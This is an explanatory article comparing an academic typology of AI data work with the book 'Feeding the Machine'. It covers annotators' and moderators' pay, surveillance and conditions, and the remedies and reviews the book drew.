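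Muldoon, Valdivia and Badger went further in 2025 and reported "no signs" that automation was removing this labour. They relied on research from 2019, which predates newer methods such as having an AI model judge another model's answers. In a version Anthropic described in 2022, a model compared answers against written principles, and its choices replaced human rankings in training the chatbot to be harmless. A model can also grade answers against a checklist like Katya's, so a professional may spend hours on one checklist that software then applies to thousands of answers.

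Another method needs no judge for many tasks. Developers build a reinforcement learning environment, a simulated workplace or piece of software in which a model practises a task and an automatic check records whether it succeeded. Some researchers think such environments could replace human feedback in some cases, 茄子 reports. Mercor evidently takes the possibility seriously, since it announced in July 2026 that it was buying Deeptune, which designs them. People still have to choose the tasks and define success, but they don't have to rate every attempt.

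These methods have not yet ended the demand for people. Late in 2026, Mercor was planning an office in Asia to win more clients there, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. Casilli told Arets in *The myth of automation* that he still expects data work to last as long as companies develop AI.

The prediction about human interpretation has held up, but it gives little indication of who will do the interpreting or how much of it there will be. Mercor's revenue comes largely from professional work that an annotator of street scenes may not be qualified to do. The people it does hire have little job security. According to Business Insider, Mercor ended a large project for Meta in November 2025 and cut thousands of contractors, then offered some of them similar work at lower pay.

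## How is the paper connected to "Feeding the Machine"?

Three of the paper's four authors, James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant, also wrote *Feeding the Machine*, a book for general readers. Canongate published it in Britain on 18 July 2024, four months after the paper came out.

In an interview with NU-Q Views' *Behind the Screen*, a publication at Northwestern University in Qatar, Graham explained how the book began. Fairwork, the project he runs, had tested its method for rating outsourcing firms at a company in Kenya that advertised ethical AI. The company gave the researchers full access, and they found workers in tears. Graham and two colleagues decided that an academic report would not be enough. He didn't name the company, but the description matches Sama, where the team did the fieldwork behind the paper's pipeline. For the book, Muldoon, Graham and Cant (2024) also drew on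 hundreds of other interviews from more than a decade of research.

An edited extract from the book, The Guardian's *Meet Mercy and Anita* (2024), gives figures for annotation only that are similar to the paper's figures for several kinds of data work. The paper's 80% estimate covers collecting and organising data as well as annotating it, but in the extract, annotation alone takes up roughly 80% of the time spent on training AI. The paper also cites a market research estimate that data collection and labelling was worth $2.22 billion in 2022 and would reach $17.1 billion by 2030. The extract gives almost the same figures for "data annotation". A newspaper editor may have shortened both passages.

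The book shares research with the paper, but Muldoon, Graham and Cant organise it around people's jobs instead of types of organisation or stages of production, so it isn't a popular version of the typology. In the extract, they also use "data work" more broadly than the paper's definition allows.

### The "extraction machine"

*Feeding the Machine* calls the system that produces AI an "extraction machine" that turns people's labour, their creative work, and resources such as electricity and water into profit and power for a few companies. DeNoma (2024), who reviewed it for the book trade newsletter Shelf Awareness, quotes the book's thesis that the practices behind AI "closely resemble previous industrial formations of control and exploitation of labour".

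According to Seaton's (2026) review in The ISCAST Journal, a Christian publication, one of their parallels is that fibre-optic cables follow the routes of old telegraph cables and come ashore at ports that merchant ships once used. This proves little by itself, since cable-layers in any century want short crossings and good harbours. The comparison with assembly lines is stronger, because many data workers repeat one small task all day under electronic surveillance, often without knowing what it is for.

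The book opens with a content moderator, and each of the seven chapters that follow begins with a person at work. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education site at the University of Texas, names these people. Most of them do work that falls outside the paper's definition of AI data work.

| Person | Job | AI data work under the paper's definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Mercy | Content moderator in Nairobi | Only if her decisions feed into AI production |
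| Anita | Annotator in Gulu, Uganda | Yes |
| Li | Machine learning engineer in London | No, the definition excludes engineers |
| Einar | Data centre technician in Iceland | No |
| Laura | Voice artist in Ireland | No, although AI companies trained models on her recordings |
| Alex | Amazon warehouse worker in Coventry, England | No |
| Tyler | Venture capital investor in Silicon Valley | No |
| Paul | Labour organiser in Africa | No |

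Li and Laura are closer to the boundary than the table suggests. Seaton describes the engineers in Li's chapter giving feedback on a language model's answers, which would be AI data work if an annotator did it. Li also worried that her employer gave too little guidance on sensitive subjects, such as whether to call a particular event a genocide. According to Publishers Weekly's *Feeding the Machine*, this left annotators, who were often poorly paid, to decide.

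Laura now competes for work with a cheap synthetic copy of her voice. Someone who records sentences for an AI client belongs in the pipeline's collection stage, but Laura made her recordings for other purposes and never agreed to their use for AI. Her case is irrelevant to the paper's question of how organisations arrange data work, but it is central to the book because "Feeding the Machine" aims to show that AI companies profit from people who never worked for them.

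Einar's chapter is about the physical side of AI and includes a prediction that data centres will consume 27% of Ireland's electricity by 2028. The paper doesn't cover the physical side, since its pipeline starts with data and leaves out the computers that process it.

### Anita and Mercy

Anita works for an outsourcing centre in Gulu, on a project for an autonomous vehicle company. She watches hours of footage of drivers, looking for signs that they are losing concentration or falling asleep. The footage is so dull that she has to fight off sleep. The company wants to build a system that monitors drivers' faces and eye movements.

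Anita's employer appears to be Sama, which had a centre in Gulu, so her workplace fits the paper's category of a specialised AI data outsourcing centre. It is less certain whether she labels new footage, which is data annotation, or corrects a model's predictions, which is data verification. The paper's example of verification is judging a driver's fatigue, as she does. Annotation still seems more likely because the manufacturer was still building the system, but the two jobs could look identical on her screen.

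Annotators like Anita earned about 800,000 Ugandan shillings a month, a little over $200, for a 45-hour week. The authors convert this to $1.16 an hour, which seems to assume that a month has exactly four weeks. Over a full year, the same pay comes to about $1.07 an hour. Unpaid overtime, which they say was possible, would lower it further.

The centre recorded nearly everything the annotators did. They passed biometric scanners on the way in, cameras covered the building, and software tracked every second of a shift. Some workers believed managers also kept informers among the staff to report attempts to form a union.

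Mercy moderated Facebook posts for Meta at an outsourcing centre in Nairobi. Her target was one item every 55 seconds during a ten-hour shift, or about 650 items if she took no breaks. Moderators there said they had to get through 500 to 1,000 a day, and 1,000 would leave only 36 seconds for each. They had to keep checking a post after finding one violation, because Meta wanted each post labelled with its most serious violation and a video that began with bullying might end in something worse.

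One day Mercy opened a video of a fatal car crash and recognised her grandfather. She ran out crying and phoned her relatives, none of whom had heard. Her supervisor comforted her and said she could have the next day off, but that she might as well finish her shift since she was already at work. More videos of the crash, filmed from other angles, then appeared on her screen.

Whether Mercy does AI data work depends on what Meta did with her decisions. Meta could have used them to train software that detects violent videos, but nothing in her story, as printed in The Guardian, shows that it did. Mercy's decisions about Facebook posts wouldn't help someone find out how a carmaker obtained its training data, so the paper is right to leave her out.

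The difference between the two women matters much less for explaining why people put up with such conditions. They seem to have had the same employer, where short contracts were common and managers reminded those who complained how easily they could be replaced. "Feeding the Machine" can describe all this as one problem because it drops the paper's boundary and calls both jobs "data work". Graham does the same in interviews, saying that data workers help to build or maintain everything from chatbots to social media feeds. Much of Mercy's work is maintenance in this sense, whereas the paper is about production.

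The broader approach makes it easier to confuse different systems. Ethics Unwrapped says that Anita labels pictures to train large language models and help driverless cars avoid obstacles. The footage she labels was for a computer vision system, not a large language model, and a reader of the paper would be less likely to mix up the two.

The stories also have limits as evidence. "Feeding the Machine" calls Mercy's case particularly upsetting but "by no means extraordinary", based on conversations with dozens of workers at three centres run by one company. Those conversations are good evidence about that company, but much weaker evidence about the millions of people around the world who, according to the book, do similar work. The book also acknowledges that some conditions at the company changed after the authors' visits.

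### What the authors want to change

In the paper, Muldoon and colleagues give regulation and labour organising only a few sentences at the end, and recommend no particular law. The book has a whole chapter on remedies, "Rewiring the machine". Seaton lists five:

- workers organising across countries and at different levels of the industry
- pressure on companies from consumers
- regulation and global agreements
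- industries that workers run themselves
- a different model of capitalism.

In *The Hidden Human Cost of AI*, an interview published by the Oxford Internet Institute, Graham (2024) gives the reasoning behind the first three. He thinks data workers' problems come from their lack of power over the institutions that govern their jobs. The work is standardised, so companies can move it quickly. If regulation raises costs in Kenya, the jobs can go to India, and then to the Philippines if India does the same. Governments in those countries therefore face a choice of "bad jobs or no jobs".

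He concludes that workers have to organise across borders, because isolated efforts are unlikely to achieve lasting change. He also concludes that regulators in rich countries have more influence than those in Nairobi or Manila, because few AI companies would give up their customers in the European Union. His example is the EU's Supply Chain Directive, which aims to make companies that operate in the EU answerable for human rights throughout their supply chains.

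The second conclusion is more convincing, because a rule that binds the buyer still applies when the buyer moves the work from Kenya to India. But a company could still automate the work or choose the cheapest country that meets the standard. The first conclusion fits awkwardly with "The typology of AI data work", which describes a shared workplace as a source of leverage for workers. If companies can move the work as easily as Graham says, the staff of one centre have little leverage unless workers elsewhere support them.

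Graham's contribution is Fairwork, which had rated almost 700 companies in 38 countries by July 2024. Ratings work best when customers can see which company they are dealing with, as they can with Uber. People who use a chatbot don't know which firms labelled its data, and some of those firms don't know what their labels are for. Fairwork therefore created a certificate for companies that sell AI products to the public. To get it, a company has to let Fairwork inspect its suppliers.

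The standards are the same everywhere, although the amount that counts as a living wage varies by country. Graham told NU-Q Views that individual consumers have very little power, but that students and other groups could demand better conditions before their institutions buy AI products. The scheme's weakness is that it relies on companies to volunteer. Graham said the average outsourcing firm is hesitant to allow the access his team needs, and a company with something to hide has even less reason to apply.

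In the 2024 interview, he also criticised the attention paid to existential risks, saying that "the real risks of AI are already right here in the present". Mercy's story is good evidence of a present harm, but it isn't evidence about the size of later risks, and a government could act on both. Graham was less dismissive when he spoke to NU-Q Views, saying he expected AI to go to "unpredictable, fascinating, and terrifying places" within a decade or two.

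### What reviewers made of the book

Reviewers mostly admired the reporting. DeNoma thought the authors proved their thesis "with convincing clarity", Publishers Weekly praised the "finely observed profiles", and Ethics Unwrapped found the detail impressive.

Kirkus Reviews was more critical of *Feeding the Machine*. It called the book "sobering and timely" but sometimes distracted, and complained that many of its warnings are not particular to AI. This is a fair objection to Alex's chapter, since warehouse work was repetitive and closely timed long before machine learning. It is a weaker objection to the whole book, because *Feeding the Machine* sets out to show that AI companies use old methods of controlling labour. Kirkus also saw "hyperexcitement" about what unions could achieve. Graham is more cautious in interviews, where he says that data workers in countries like Kenya have "an enormous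 structural disadvantage".

Ethics Unwrapped expected many readers to find the book "a bit of an overwrought attack on the excesses of capitalism". In *Robot Review of Books #11 & #12*, the media theorist Gary Hall asked whether the authors' choice of an accessible, jargon-free style was neutral.

Neither Kirkus nor Ethics Unwrapped raises the most obvious economic objection, that these jobs may be better than anything else the workers could get. The evidence for it is good. The randomised trial in Nairobi found that training and a referral to Sama raised applicants' earnings, and Anita's story also supports it. On her way to work she passes former colleagues selling vegetables or popcorn by the road, and the authors write that nobody leaves the centre willingly. But the trial's earnings figures can't show whether the extra money makes up for work like Mercy's.

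Graham comes closest to a reply when he quotes the economist Joan Robinson, who said that being exploited by capitalists is far less miserable than not being exploited at all. He therefore accepts that a worker may be worse off without the job. He sees this as a reason to put the legal burden on the companies that buy the work, so that poorer countries don't have to compete by keeping conditions bad. In the extract, the authors also treat the lack of alternatives as the source of the employer's power, since workers who could end up selling popcorn are in no position to bargain.

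The two sides could therefore agree that Anita is better off with her job and still disagree about whether her employer treats her fairly. Her defenders would compare her pay with a living wage, while her employer's defenders would compare it with what she could earn at the market. The practical question is whether she would lose her job if standards were higher. Sama raised its base pay in 2023 and lost Meta's contract in 2026, but the gap of more than two years makes this weak evidence that it lost the contract because of wages.
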